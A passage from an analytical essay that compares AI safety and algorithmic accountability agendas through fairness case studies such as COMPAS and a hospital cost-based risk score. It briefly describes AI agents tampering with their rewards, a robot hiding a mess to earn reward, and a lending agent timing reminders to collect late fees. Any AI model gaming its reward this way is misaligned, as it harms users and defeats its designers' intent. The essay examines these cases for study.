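Some of the marks are debatable. Loss of control counts as set aside for Amodei and colleagues because they decline to argue from superintelligence, but they do discuss agents that tamper with their own rewards. Russell and colleagues have an entry on liability, which is a kind of redress, but they ask how lawsuits might delay useful technology, not how an injured person could win one. In the last row, AI Now's 2017 demand that public agencies stop using "black box" systems is conditional, since an agency could resume using a system once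 outsiders had reviewed it. A stricter reader would put a dash there, which would leave the whole row empty.

### Reasons for leaving a problem out

Of the 44 cells not marked "Treated", only eight are stated exclusions, and seven of those come from *Concrete Problems*. The other 36 are dashes, which mark problems that a document left out without saying so.

The most common reason given for setting a problem aside was that other people were already working on it. Readers can check this claim. Amodei and colleagues could point to active research on fairness, which the FAT/ML workshops confirm. The FAT/ML principles referred readers to the OECD's privacy principles and to the Belmont Report, a US text on the ethics of research on people. Both date from around 1980, so some of the work that made a problem "well-covered elsewhere" was written before anyone could infer a person's drug use from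 social media posts. The reason holds only if the other work covers the problem as it arises in algorithmic systems, which a general literature on the topic may not do.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" avoided superintelligence for a different reason, which was that discussing it invites speculation. The paper set aside the scenario but kept several of the technical problems first raised in connection with it. This exclusion is weaker than it looks because it depends on the evidence at the time, and a speculative scenario may have test results a decade later.

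The first AI Now report had a near-term scope, which explains the dash for loss of control but little else in that column. In 2016, attackers were already breaking into computer systems and governments were arguing about autonomous weapons. Badly chosen objectives were a near-term problem too. A near-term report could have covered all three, so the organisers' choice of four social themes probably explains more of the omissions.

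Nobody explained why the 2015 priorities omitted discrimination or why ACM's statement omitted physical accidents. Matthews later described ACM's aim as enabling oversight, which explains why fairness is not one of the statement's principles. It does not explain why accidents are missing, since oversight is as useful for a surgical robot as for a credit score. The nine principles that ACM announced in 2022 include legitimacy, security and privacy, which would fill three of the dashes in its column. This suggests that ACM had not carefully considered some of its earlier omissions.

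### Addressees and remedies

The documents also differ in whom they ask to act, which is easier to see with a real case. *Quality Criteria for Algorithmic Processes* (Rohde, 2018) refers to an Australian scandal in which software that checked welfare payments wrongly assigned debts to 20,000 people. The software spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. But her $13,000 averages out at $500 a fortnight, so the software calculated that she had failed to report $500 for each fortnight on benefits and owed money back.

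The software met its requirement, but the requirement rested on the false assumption that people earn steadily. Russell and colleagues would ask researchers to study how such requirements go wrong. *Concrete Problems* offers less, because the software did not use machine learning and a machine learning researcher would find little in it to improve. Both documents call for research, which is slow and will not repay anyone's money, although a good method could prevent the same mistake in many other systems.

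FAT/ML's "Principles for Accountable Algorithms" gives the duties to the developer and relies mainly on documentation. A developer who followed it would have published a contact for complaints and checked a random sample by hand before launch. A few dozen files of people with irregular work would probably have exposed the averaging. The ACM council's "Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability" also gives duties to the agency, which keeps records and answers for the debts, and to regulators, who encourage ways to contest them.

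AI Now relies most on government authority. In 2016 it wanted the US government to change laws that deterred outside testing, and in 2017 it said public agencies should stop using unreviewed systems. The Australian case supports the 2017 approach because the user was the government itself, and a regulator that can only "encourage" has little influence over a department that expects to recover a large sum.

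The documents' intended audiences explain some of the entries in the table. A paper for machine learning researchers has no obvious place for redress, since no experiment can give a claimant the right to appeal. But audience doesn't explain why the FAT/ML principles, which are for developers and product managers, cover neither security nor specification errors, since developers are responsible for both.

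### The Asilomar Principles

In January 2017, between the two AI Now reports, the Future of Life Institute held a second conference at Asilomar, which produced 23 principles for AI. The principles show how the institute's concerns had changed since the open letter, though they are not one of the six agenda documents.

According to Rohde, the organisers drafted the Asilomar principles by compiling a list from existing proposals and sending it to the participants for comment. Small groups revised the list at the conference, and then everyone voted on each version of each principle. Only those with at least 90 percent support were kept. Because eleven objectors in a hundred could block a principle, the rule favoured vague wording. That may be why one principle calls for a "constructive and healthy" exchange between researchers and policymakers, a goal that is hard to oppose.

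Five of the Asilomar principles concern research, thirteen concern ethics and values, and five concern longer-term issues. The research principles call for funding work on beneficial AI, in law and social science as well as computer science, and for developers to cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety. The ethical principles cover privacy, shared prosperity, human control over which decisions to delegate to AI, and avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons. The longer-term principles go further than anything in the 2015 letter, calling for planning against catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact and for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves. They also advise against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, because there is no consensus on them.

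Two principles come close to the accountability researchers' concerns. Under one, people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. Under the other, an autonomous system involved in a judicial decision should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. So by 2017 the institute had taken up explanation and auditing, at least for courts, though neither has its own entry in the 2015 priorities. It had still not taken up discrimination. None of the 23 principles mentions it, although the best-known evidence of bias in software at the time was ProPublica's investigation of risk scores used in courts.

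### Rohde's comparison

Noëlle Rohde compared the Asilomar Principles with the FAT/ML principles and ACM's statement for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that wanted to draw up its own criteria for algorithms. For each document, she asked who wrote it and why, what it requires and of whom, and where it is strong or weak. She relied on close reading, without a coding scheme or counts, so another reader could reach different verdicts from the same texts.

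She admired ACM's statement for covering algorithms from data collection to the correction of mistakes and for assigning duties to many kinds of people. She also credited ACM with admitting that openness can conflict with privacy and trade secrets. Her main complaints were that the principles are abstract and nonbinding and hardly address the ethical use of algorithms.

She considered the FAT/ML text the most practical of the three because of its Social Impact Statement, but too narrow because it was addressed only to developers and product designers. She also objected, a year before the satire about mulching the elderly, that a system could violate everyone's rights equally and still count as fair. She is less convincing when she classes every principle except fairness as technical, since appointing someone to correct mistakes is an organisational matter.

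Rohde also criticises the FAT/ML authors for giving "no consideration" to data protection, although she had reported two pages earlier that they left it out on purpose and said where to find it. A critic can fairly call that exclusion a mistake, but should answer the authors' reason for it rather than treat it as an oversight.

She praises the Asilomar Principles for their breadth, their attention to research funding, and their appeal to human dignity and rights. She contradicts herself about how well they identify who should act. She calls their failure to do so one of their "most serious drawbacks", but in her conclusions she writes that they capture the range of responsible people "particularly well". The criticism is easier to defend, since most of the 23 principles don't say who is responsible.

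According to Rohde, none of the three texts considers prohibiting a system that fails to meet the criteria. She thought a categorical ban should be possible where a system might undermine human rights. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's own summary, *Quality Criteria for Algorithms*, repeats this point, along with the complaint that the texts neglect politics. Rohde's finding agrees with the last row of the table, but it depends on which texts she selected. The first recommendation of the second AI Now report, published nine months before her paper, would have been the obvious counterexample.

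### Hagendorff's counts

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) made a larger comparison, recording which of 22 issues each of 22 guidelines covered rather than judging quality. Hagendorff counted an issue as covered if at least one paragraph explicitly discussed it. He excluded isolated mentions, except in guidelines so short that they contained only such mentions.

His sample includes three of the six agenda documents, and the Asilomar Principles as well:

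| Document | Words | Issues covered, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now 2016 | 11,530 | 13 |
| Asilomar Principles | 646 | 12 |
| AI Now 2017 | 18,273 | 9 |
| FAT/ML principles | 1,359 | 5 |

Hagendorff's selection omits the 2015 priorities, *Concrete Problems* and ACM's statement. He left out scientific papers on specific aspects of AI ethics, which would exclude *Concrete Problems*. He also left out guidelines about algorithms rather than AI, which probably excluded ACM's statement, though he kept the FAT/ML principles, which are also about algorithms.

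The low figure for AI Now 2017 is odd, because the report is the longer of AI Now's two and covers more than twice as many of the problems in the table of twelve as its predecessor. The marks in Hagendorff (2019), the preprint of *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, partly explain the figure. The 2017 report gets no mark for the future of employment, although one of its four chapters is on labour, and none for accountability, although AI Now explicitly calls for it in two of the report's ten recommendations. Hagendorff later widened the employment row to include workers' rights, but the report's total stayed at nine, perhaps because he considered the chapter to be more about management than employment. Even so, a reader who relied on the count would think AI Now had lost interest in work, although the 2017 report discusses Uber's drivers.

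Privacy and fairness appeared most often across the whole sample, in 18 guidelines each, followed by accountability in 17. Hagendorff observed that the most popular issues tend to be ones engineers can address with a technical fix. He linked this to the fact that most authors were men, counting one woman among the thirteen behind the FAT/ML principles, and contrasted this technical focus with the broader social view of AI Now, which is led by women. The contrast is real, but it rests largely on a single organisation. AI Now also differed from the FAT/ML group in its disciplines, its purpose and the length of its publications, and the counts cannot separate the effect of gender from the effects of these other differences.

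Hagendorff's largest mistake was his 2019 claim that none of the guidelines discussed existential threats, which he called the "most striking" omission. His sample included the Asilomar Principles, one of which is about existential risks and another about superintelligence. Brief mentions were supposed to count in a list that short (646 words). In the published version, Hagendorff still held that the guidelines did not discuss artificial general intelligence, but now thought the omission justifiable because the technology was "purely speculative". He added that those who fear superintelligence more often lack technical experience, and named Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both the 2015 priorities and a leading AI textbook, does not fit that description.

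### What a count can show

Whether a document contains a word is a poor test of whether it addresses the problem. ACM's statement uses the word "privacy" twice, both times as a reason for not disclosing data, and none of its principles protects anyone's privacy. The statement mentions "employment" as an area where algorithms make decisions, but does not discuss lost jobs.

Hagendorff's one-paragraph rule avoids most such errors but introduces others. His category of "fairness, non-discrimination, justice" is so broad that the Asilomar Principles get a mark for it, presumably because they call for AI's benefits to be shared widely. Someone could share those benefits widely and still use a hiring filter that rejects good candidates from one group. Each mark also counts the same, however much a document says about the issue. The Asilomar Principles average 54 words on each issue they cover,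 while the 2017 AI Now report averages about 2,000.

Rankings depend on how the categories are drawn, so two researchers can read the same documents the same way and still rank different principles first. In the largest of these studies, *Worldwide AI ethics*, Corrêa and colleagues (2023) reviewed 200 guidelines. According to *The fragmentation of responsible AI*, a later comparison of such counts, they found 17 principles, the most frequent of which combined transparency, explainability and auditability. Hagendorff had put these under three separate headings, which covered 16, 10 and 12 guidelines. Had he merged them, the combined heading would have covered at least 16 guidelines and possibly all 22, which would have put it ahead of privacy and fairness.

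Counting is still the only practical way to survey 200 documents, and it can reveal gaps that nobody would notice in one text. For example, Hagendorff found that very few guidelines discuss the low-paid labour and energy behind AI systems. *The fragmentation of responsible AI* concludes that researchers should examine what such principles leave out as closely as what they contain. But a count only suggests where to look, and anyone who claims that a document omits a problem has to read it first, as the two overlooked Asilomar principles show.

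## Whether algorithmic discrimination counts as an AI accident

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists algorithmic discrimination under "Related Problems in Safety" but leaves it to others. Amodei and colleagues thought many of these related problems overlap with accidents, but they did not explain which cases of discrimination do.

Whether algorithmic discrimination counts as an accident affects what researchers should do about it. If it does, designers may be able to prevent it by writing better objectives or detecting unfamiliar data, both of which safety researchers already work on. Otherwise, these methods may not reduce it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) defines an accident as harmful, unintended behavior that results from poor design. Three well-known cases meet these conditions to very different degrees.

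### Google Photos

In June 2015 Google Photos, an app that sorts pictures by what they show, labelled photographs of two Black people as gorillas. One of them, the software developer Jacky Alciné, posted the result on Twitter. Google apologised and removed the label. When the magazine Wired tested the app in 2018, a search for gorillas still returned nothing, even in a collection that contained pictures of them.

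The mislabeling was almost certainly an accident. Nobody at Google wanted the label, and although it injured no one physically, Amodei and colleagues include offensive output among the failures that concern them. Outsiders can only guess at the design flaw, but the training pictures may have included too few people with dark skin, which would make this a case of distributional shift.

The loss function may also have contributed, if it penalised every wrong label equally. Suppose the classifier assigns a 60 percent probability to a picture showing a gorilla and 40 percent to it showing a person. With a penalty of 1 for any mistake, the label "gorilla" has an expected loss of 0.4 and "person" has an expected loss of 0.6, so the classifier chooses "gorilla". If the penalty for labelling a person a gorilla is 100 instead, the expected loss of "gorilla" rises to 40. The classifier would then choose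 "gorilla" only when the probability of a person was below about 1 percent.

More pictures would help with the first flaw. Fixing the second requires engineers to anticipate insulting mistakes, and a team that has never faced such insults may overlook some. Removing the label has the same limitation, since it prevents only one mistake that Google already knows about.

### A health score that predicted costs

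In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* of commercial software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software gave each patient a risk score, which it calculated without using race. The researchers examined the records of almost 50,000 patients at one large hospital, about 6,000 of them Black, and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

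The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who received extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

This case closely fits the 2016 paper's category of a wrong objective function. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one will cost $10,000 next year and the other $8,000, because she lives far from a clinic and sees a doctor less often. Software that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second patient lower. If the hospital's purpose is to find the sickest patients, this is a wrong objective in the 2016 paper's sense, because more data would not correct the ranking. The researchers worked with the vendor on a new target that combined cost with health, and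 this reduced their measure of the bias by 84 percent.

The case also resembles the problem of scalable oversight. A doctor can judge how ill a patient is, but assessing every patient takes time, while billing records are already available.

One difficulty is deciding whose intentions determine whether the harm was an accident. The vendor set out to predict costs, and its software did so quite accurately. That was the wrong objective for a hospital that wanted to find the sickest patients, but the right one for an insurer that wanted to find the most expensive patients, so for the insurer the result was no accident. The patient with the $8,000 bill would miss out on extra care in both cases.

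### COMPAS

US courts use the software COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer its questionnaire when they enter jail. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the technical account of ProPublica's investigation, compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants with what those defendants did over the next two years. The main results were:

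| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share classed as higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share classed as low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those classed as higher risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the first two rows, which show that COMPAS made mistakes in opposite directions for black and white defendants. Northpointe defended the software by pointing out that it sorted both groups correctly at about the same rate, as the third row shows. A judge who sees a high score can rely on it about equally for either group.

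Both descriptions are correct. This is the conflict over base rates that the second AI Now report raised, and the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova gave a formula for it in 2016. Take a group of N defendants, of whom a share p reoffend (the base rate). The software misses some share of the reoffenders, the false negative rate (FNR), so it correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) people. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of all flags that are correct. For every correct flag there are then (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

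FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the positive predictive value is 0.6 and the false negative rate is 0.3 in both groups. If half of the first group reoffend, its false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 46.7 percent. If a fifth of the second group reoffend, its false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 11.7 percent.

Better prediction would lower both groups' false positive rates without changing the ratio between them. With a positive predictive value of 0.9 and a false negative rate of 0.1, the false positive rates fall to 10 and 2.5 percent, still a ratio of four to one. The court could insist on a false positive rate of 11.7 percent for both groups while keeping the positive predictive value at 0.6, but the software could then flag only 17.5 percent of the first group's reoffenders instead of 70 percent.

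Different reoffending rates account for much of the gap between the false positive rates, but not all of it. ProPublica's figures imply that slightly more than half of the black defendants and about 39 percent of the white defendants reoffended. With these base rates, software that was equally reliable for both groups by the other two measures would still have a false positive rate about 1.7 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was almost 2, largely because COMPAS rated a larger share of white reoffenders as low risk.

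The base rates are doubtful. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) describes a mistake that left too many reoffenders in ProPublica's dataset. Correcting it lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, because the first is calculated only from people who did not reoffend and the second only from people who did. The share of correct flags depends on both groups, so the figures that favour Northpointe in the third row are probably too high.

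COMPAS does not fit the definition of an accident well. If Northpointe wanted scores that were equally reliable for both groups, it roughly got them. A designer who knew that the base rates differed should also have expected unequal false positive rates. Without perfect prediction, equally reliable scores could have had equal false positive rates only if the software missed a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in the other. The software can therefore harm people by wrongly classing them as dangerous even when it works as its designer planned.

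COMPAS could still be an accident in one way. If rearrest is a bad proxy for reoffending, just as cost was for illness, then the objective was wrong. The test, according to the summary in mathbabe's *ProPublica report recidivism risk models are racist* (2016), was whether people "actually" got rearrested. Suppose that 30 percent of each group commit another offence, but police catch 80 percent of the offenders in one group and 50 percent in the other. The records will then show base rates of 24 and 15 percent, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. Nobody knows how much of the difference in Broward County arose this way, because the records do not include offences that the police never discovered.

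### The accented-speech experiment

Amodei and colleagues proposed an experiment on a disparity between groups, though they did not describe it in those terms. They observed that speech recognisers trained only on small datasets do badly on accented speech and are usually overconfident about their wrong transcriptions. They challenged researchers to train a recogniser on a standard dataset so that it would be well calibrated on noisy and accented speech too. A well-calibrated recogniser's confidence matches its accuracy, so if it transcribes 1,000 words with 90 percent confidence, it should get about 900 right.

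Suppose a bank's telephone system correctly transcribes 95 percent of words from callers with a standard accent and 75 percent from callers with a foreign one, and reports 95 percent confidence for both. To meet the challenge, it would have to lower its reported confidence for the second group to about 75 percent, but it would not have to transcribe their speech more accurately, because the experiment calls for "well-calibrated results (if not necessarily good results)".

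This would still be useful, because a system that detects that it is doing badly can pass the caller to an employee, whereas an overconfident one might send money to the wrong account. But callers with a foreign accent would wait longer for the same service. An accountability researcher would measure the gap of 20 percentage points and want the bank to close it. Training on several kinds of data at once, a method Amodei and colleagues also mention, might close the gap. One of them had found that it helped speech recognisers cope with new kinds of speech.

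Accents often reflect national origin, so a recogniser that fails on accented speech serves some nationalities worse than others. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats this failure as distributional shift, so its agenda in effect includes one form of discrimination. That diagnosis works because everyone agrees that the recogniser should have written down the words the caller spoke. Everyone also agrees on what the system should have done with the photographs. But people disagree about which defendants COMPAS should have flagged, because they disagree about how to divide the unavoidable mistakes between groups.

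### A definition of safety without intent

Four months after *Concrete Problems*, Varshney and Alemzadeh's *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) adapted a definition of safety from safety engineering that does not depend on the designer's intent. They define safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful outcomes. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known. Uncertainty remains when they are unknown, for example because the training data may not resemble the cases the system will handle. An unwanted outcome counts as harmful only if its severity for people exceeds some threshold.

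By this definition, software can work as specified and still be unsafe. Varshney and Alemzadeh explicitly include decisions on parole, medical treatment and loans, where they consider the harm serious and almost immediate.

They treat fairness as a "safety reserve", like the margin by which a bridge can carry more than its expected load. They base this on the four-fifths rule from US employment law, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. They invert the ratio, so the expected harm to a protected group can be at most 5/4 of the expected harm to everyone else.

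As printed, their formula compares the total harm to each group, so it would allow members of a small group to suffer far more than other people. If the protected group made up a tenth of the population, each member could bear 11 times as much expected harm as other people. They evidently mean the average harm per person, since they want outcomes for protected groups to be "not much more harmful".

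COMPAS exceeds this limit if the harm is being wrongly classed as higher risk, because 45 percent is 1.96 times 23 percent. It is well within the limit if the designer instead measures the share of flags that are wrong, which is 37 percent for black defendants and 41 percent for white defendants. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore make COMPAS a safety matter but do not settle the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe.

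They recognise that people judge the same decision differently. In their own work on loans for solar panels in rural India, an applicant wanted approval, the lender wanted repayment, and society wanted equal treatment of groups. The usual loss function represents only the lender's view. Surnames in the region strongly indicate religion and caste, and using them made predictions a couple of percentage points more accurate but less fair. As with race in Friedler's work, removing them was not enough to make the predictions fair.

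Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count the effects of advertising as a safety issue. A woman who sees an advertisement for a lower-paid job may eventually have a worse life, but they consider this harm too delayed and hypothetical. Their criterion excludes the finding about Google's job advertisements that Michael Tschantz had presented at the first FAT/ML workshop. It would presumably also exclude the Google Photos labels, since photo sorting is the same kind of information product.

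Their definition gives some reason to doubt this line, because it assigns costs to sets of events as well as to single events. Suppose 10 million women see the worse advertisement, and one in 10,000 of them misses a job that pays $20,000 a year more. Each woman's expected loss is $2 a year, but the 1,000 who miss out lose a total of $20 million a year.

The two definitions published in 2016 therefore agree about the health score but not about the other two cases. The Google Photos labels count as an accident, but they probably fall outside Varshney and Alemzadeh's definition of a safety issue. That definition does cover COMPAS, which is probably not an accident.

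### Safety as the prevention of harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose the widest definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. It has no condition about intent or severity, so research on preventing any of the three cases would qualify.

They argue against two narrower definitions of the field, one that limits safety mainly to catastrophes that future systems might cause and another that limits it to the methods of safety engineering. They want a definition that explains why the field's existing projects belong together and also helps reduce harm.

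On the first point, they observe that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material. A researcher who studies only the bomb-making instructions will miss part of the explanation. The accented-speech experiment supports their argument, because the same method would detect unfamiliar voices and unfamiliar road conditions. COMPAS supports it less well, because a technique that makes a powerful agent controllable would not help a court decide whether to equalise false positive rates.

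Their argument about reducing harm is weaker. They imagine one community that chooses projects and experts solely by how much harm each is likely to prevent, and two others that use the same test but consider only catastrophes or only engineering. The first community does better almost by construction, because narrowing the options cannot improve on the best choice. But real funders do not know how much harm a project will prevent. They might make better decisions within a narrow field they understand than across a broad one, where they would have to compare biased risk scores with the loss of control over future systems.

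Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical advice does not depend on this comparison. They want researchers on social and catastrophic harms to publish in the same places, and companies to stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams. They do not expect these changes to disadvantage work on catastrophic risk, which would keep its priority if it prevented the most harm. They suspect that it does not prevent the most harm, but give no estimate.

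They also cite the accident definition in *Concrete Problems* as an example of their own view. This goes too far, because *Concrete Problems* limits accidents to unintended behaviour and puts fairness in another class of problem. But its heading "Related Problems in Safety" suggests that Amodei and colleagues saw accidents as only one part of safety, so they could have accepted the wider definition of safety without calling discrimination an accident.

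Even this definition leaves out some of what accountability researchers do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini write that proposals for accountability aim mainly at justice for people AI has harmed, and that questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. For example, a defendant in Broward County who wins the right to challenge her COMPAS score may get justice without making the tool any safer for the next defendant.

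### Choice and responsibility

In their re-examination of the 2016 paper, Raji and Dobbe object to the word "accident" because it defines failure by the designer's intent and assumes that this intent is benevolent. They use Netflix as their example of a side effect. The company released customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and customers sued over the exposure of private information. Video records have unusually strong legal protection in the United States, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise without it, because the data had made its product better.

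None of Raji and Dobbe's four cases is about discrimination, but their objection applies to COMPAS. ProPublica pointed out in its reply to Northpointe that the software's customers are mainly judges, and that its performance looks very different to defendants, particularly those wrongly classed as future criminals. If the customer's purpose defines success, a defendant's complaint is not evidence that the system failed. Raji and Dobbe want designers to agree on safety requirements with a wider range of people, and affected communities to have a real way to dissent.

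Krueger, whom Amodei and colleagues thanked for his comments on their paper, later made a similar complaint about discussions of human extinction. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) argues that "accident" suggests an effect nobody could have predicted, and so excuses developers who should have known better.

In reply, several people disagreed with Krueger about the word. One pointed out that people are blamed for accidents all the time, and that President Carter's commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station assigned plenty of blame. Another noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still hold Boeing responsible. They seem to be right about ordinary English. The FAT/ML premise that a human is always ultimately responsible is also compatible with calling something an accident.

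Krueger makes a better point when he writes that "a known side-effect is not an accident". Harm from software can stop being an accident once people know what it does. The vendor of the health score may not have realised that it ranked equally sick patients differently by race. A hospital that read the 2019 study and went on ranking patients by cost would have chosen that result. Similarly, any court that has used COMPAS since 2016 could have known about its unequal error rates, so it cannot call them unexpected, though they may be defensible.

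In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) propose structure as a third category of risk, alongside accident and misuse. They think the two older categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, either a malicious user or a system that misbehaved. A structural explanation covers the earlier incentives and conditions that made the harm likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that a risk is structural when changing one person's or organisation's behaviour would barely change the risk.

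They illustrate this with the fatal Uber crash in Arizona. The car detected the pedestrian early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off emergency braking because an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project, and more competent engineers would have faced the same pressure.

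Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves do not count discrimination as structural. They mention "accidental algorithmic bias" as a risk that single companies or countries can deal with. This is true of the Google Photos labels and largely true of the health score, since one vendor could change what the score predicts. But the spending gap behind the score would remain, and any other vendor that predicted costs from the same bills would repeat the mistake.

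COMPAS fits the structural category best of the three. If Northpointe withdrew it, another company's software would face the same base rates and arithmetic, and so would a judge who tried to be equally reliable for both groups without software. To avoid simply moving the mistakes elsewhere, a remedy might have to change policing, poverty or the use of predictions in court.

The word "structure" does not solve Krueger's problem, however. One person who replied to him observed that a structural explanation suggests that no person or organisation was in the wrong. Northpointe could readily accept such an explanation. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but still thought that structural risk was often the better description. The structural account is useful for finding remedies, but someone still has to decide whether to keep using the score.

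### Official definitions of an incident

Organisations that collect reports of harm from AI have mostly avoided the question of intent. In 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to certain harms, including violations of human rights and breaches of laws that protect fundamental and labour rights. Because the definition lists "use" separately from "malfunction", a system can cause an incident while working as its designer intended. A discriminatory health score or risk score would count if it violated someone's rights.

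The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, is broader still. It accepts alleged harms and near misses in which an AI system played a part, without requiring proof that the system was badly designed. It includes ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, the Google Photos labels and the health score. Inclusion shows that someone has reported a harm, but does not settle whether the vendor's defence was correct.

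Researchers who use the database sometimes bring the old distinction back. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* describes a review of the 92 incidents in the database in 2021. Eight involved some malicious intent, and the paper concludes that if these examples are representative, most AI incidents are accidents. This counts every non-malicious incident as an accident. The paper also mentions an existing scheme that separates accidental, negligent, innocuous and malicious failures. Under that scheme, a reviewer would have to ask whether the vendor of a biased score had been careless, which the simpler count does not require.

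The European Union's AI Act has a narrower category, the "serious incident", which matters more because companies have to report it to a regulator. It covers incidents and malfunctions that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination that breaches them counts even if nobody is physically hurt.

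The reporting duty applies to providers of high-risk systems, so an app that sorts holiday photographs would normally be exempt, even if its labels were insulting. Software that helps a public authority decide who receives healthcare, or helps the police assess whether someone will reoffend, can be high-risk. Its provider would still have to determine whether unequal results broke the law. EU equality law allows some practices with unequal effects if they serve a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The provider of a tool like COMPAS in the EU could argue that equally reliable scores were a legitimate aim, and the regulator would have to decide whether that aim justified the difference in false positive rates.

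## Automated decision systems and intelligent agents as objects of concern

Accountability researchers mostly had in mind software like COMPAS, which gives a judge a score, while safety researchers mostly had in mind machines like the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems*, which mops the floor itself. Each field chose mathematics to suit the systems it had in mind, and some failures that are easy to express in one field's formulas are nearly invisible in the other's.

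### A threshold and a policy

A typical automated decision system computes a score s(x) from facts x about a person, and approves an application when

s(x) ≥ t

where the designer chooses the threshold t. To judge such a rule, an accountability researcher collects many decisions, finds out which were mistaken, and compares the false positive and false negative rates of different groups.

An agent follows a policy, π(a|s), the probability that it takes action a in state s (here the agent's situation, not a score). Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. A safety researcher asks how far behavior that earns a high total can differ from what people want, as when the robot earns its reward by hiding the mess.

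The threshold rule is a special case of a policy, one that approves with probability 1 when the score reaches t and 0 otherwise. The mathematics therefore allows a safety researcher to study a bank's software, or an accountability researcher to study a robot. But each formalism draws attention to some facts and away from others.

Unlike a sum of rewards, error rates compared across groups show who suffers from a system's mistakes. Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses 100 good borrowers a year, and each refusal costs the bank $200 in profit. The total is −$20,000 whether the borrowers live all over the city or in one neighbourhood, so an agent that maximises profit has no basis for choosing between the two outcomes. The designer could add a penalty for unequal errors, but only after someone has thought of the problem.

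The sum of rewards, by contrast, is taken over time. Suppose the bank also lets its software set fees and send reminders, and rewards it for income. The software may learn that people who pay a few days late bring in the most money, and start sending reminders after the due date. An auditor who compared error rates would find nothing wrong, because everyone the software approved repaid and the mistakes could be equally rare in every group.

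Neither formula covers who gets to choose t or the reward. A refused applicant has no say in either.

### One lender, described twice

Suppose a bank earns $200 when a borrower repays and loses $800 when one defaults. It breaks even at an 80 percent chance of repayment, because 0.8 × 200 = 0.2 × 800, so it sets its approval threshold t at 0.8. A thousand people a year apply from a neighbourhood where the bank has made only ten loans, of which seven were repaid. The software therefore gives everyone from the neighbourhood a score of 0.7 and refuses them all, although 85 percent of them would repay.

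Judged as a fixed rule, this has a false negative rate of 100 percent, the worst possible, because it turns away all 850 good borrowers. An auditor who had that figure would need no other evidence, but nobody has it, because the bank knows the outcomes only of the loans it made. The company with the hiring filter avoided this problem by interviewing everyone during its trial.

Now suppose the bank retrains its software every year. Because it makes no new loans in the neighbourhood, it gets no new repayment data there, and its estimate is still seven out of ten after a decade and 10,000 applications. If nine of the first ten borrowers had repaid in a place where the true rate was 70 percent, the bank would have gone on lending, lost money and corrected its estimate. Retraining therefore corrects overestimates but not underestimates that stop the bank from lending. Where the true rate is 85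 percent, there is about an 18 percent chance that seven or fewer of the first ten borrowers will repay, so bad luck alone would shut out almost one in five such neighbourhoods.

The agent formalism can represent this problem, because the state can include the bank's records and each approval adds to them. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the true rate is 85 percent, and a 70 percent chance that it is 70 percent. A loan is worth $50 on average in the first case and −$100 in the second. A trial of 100 loans therefore has an expected loss of

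100 × (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50) = $5,500

If the trial shows that the true rate is 85 percent, the bank can earn $50,000 a year in the neighbourhood from then on. With γ = 0.9 per year, those later profits are worth $450,000 today, or $135,000 after allowing for the 30 percent chance of this result. An agent would run the trial with γ = 0.9 but not with γ = 0.

*Concrete Problems* treats exploration as a danger because an agent may try something disastrous, but in bank lending much of the harm comes from an agent that does not explore. Trial loans can also do harm, since some of the people who default will damage their credit or lose their savings, and the bank's reward doesn't include those losses.

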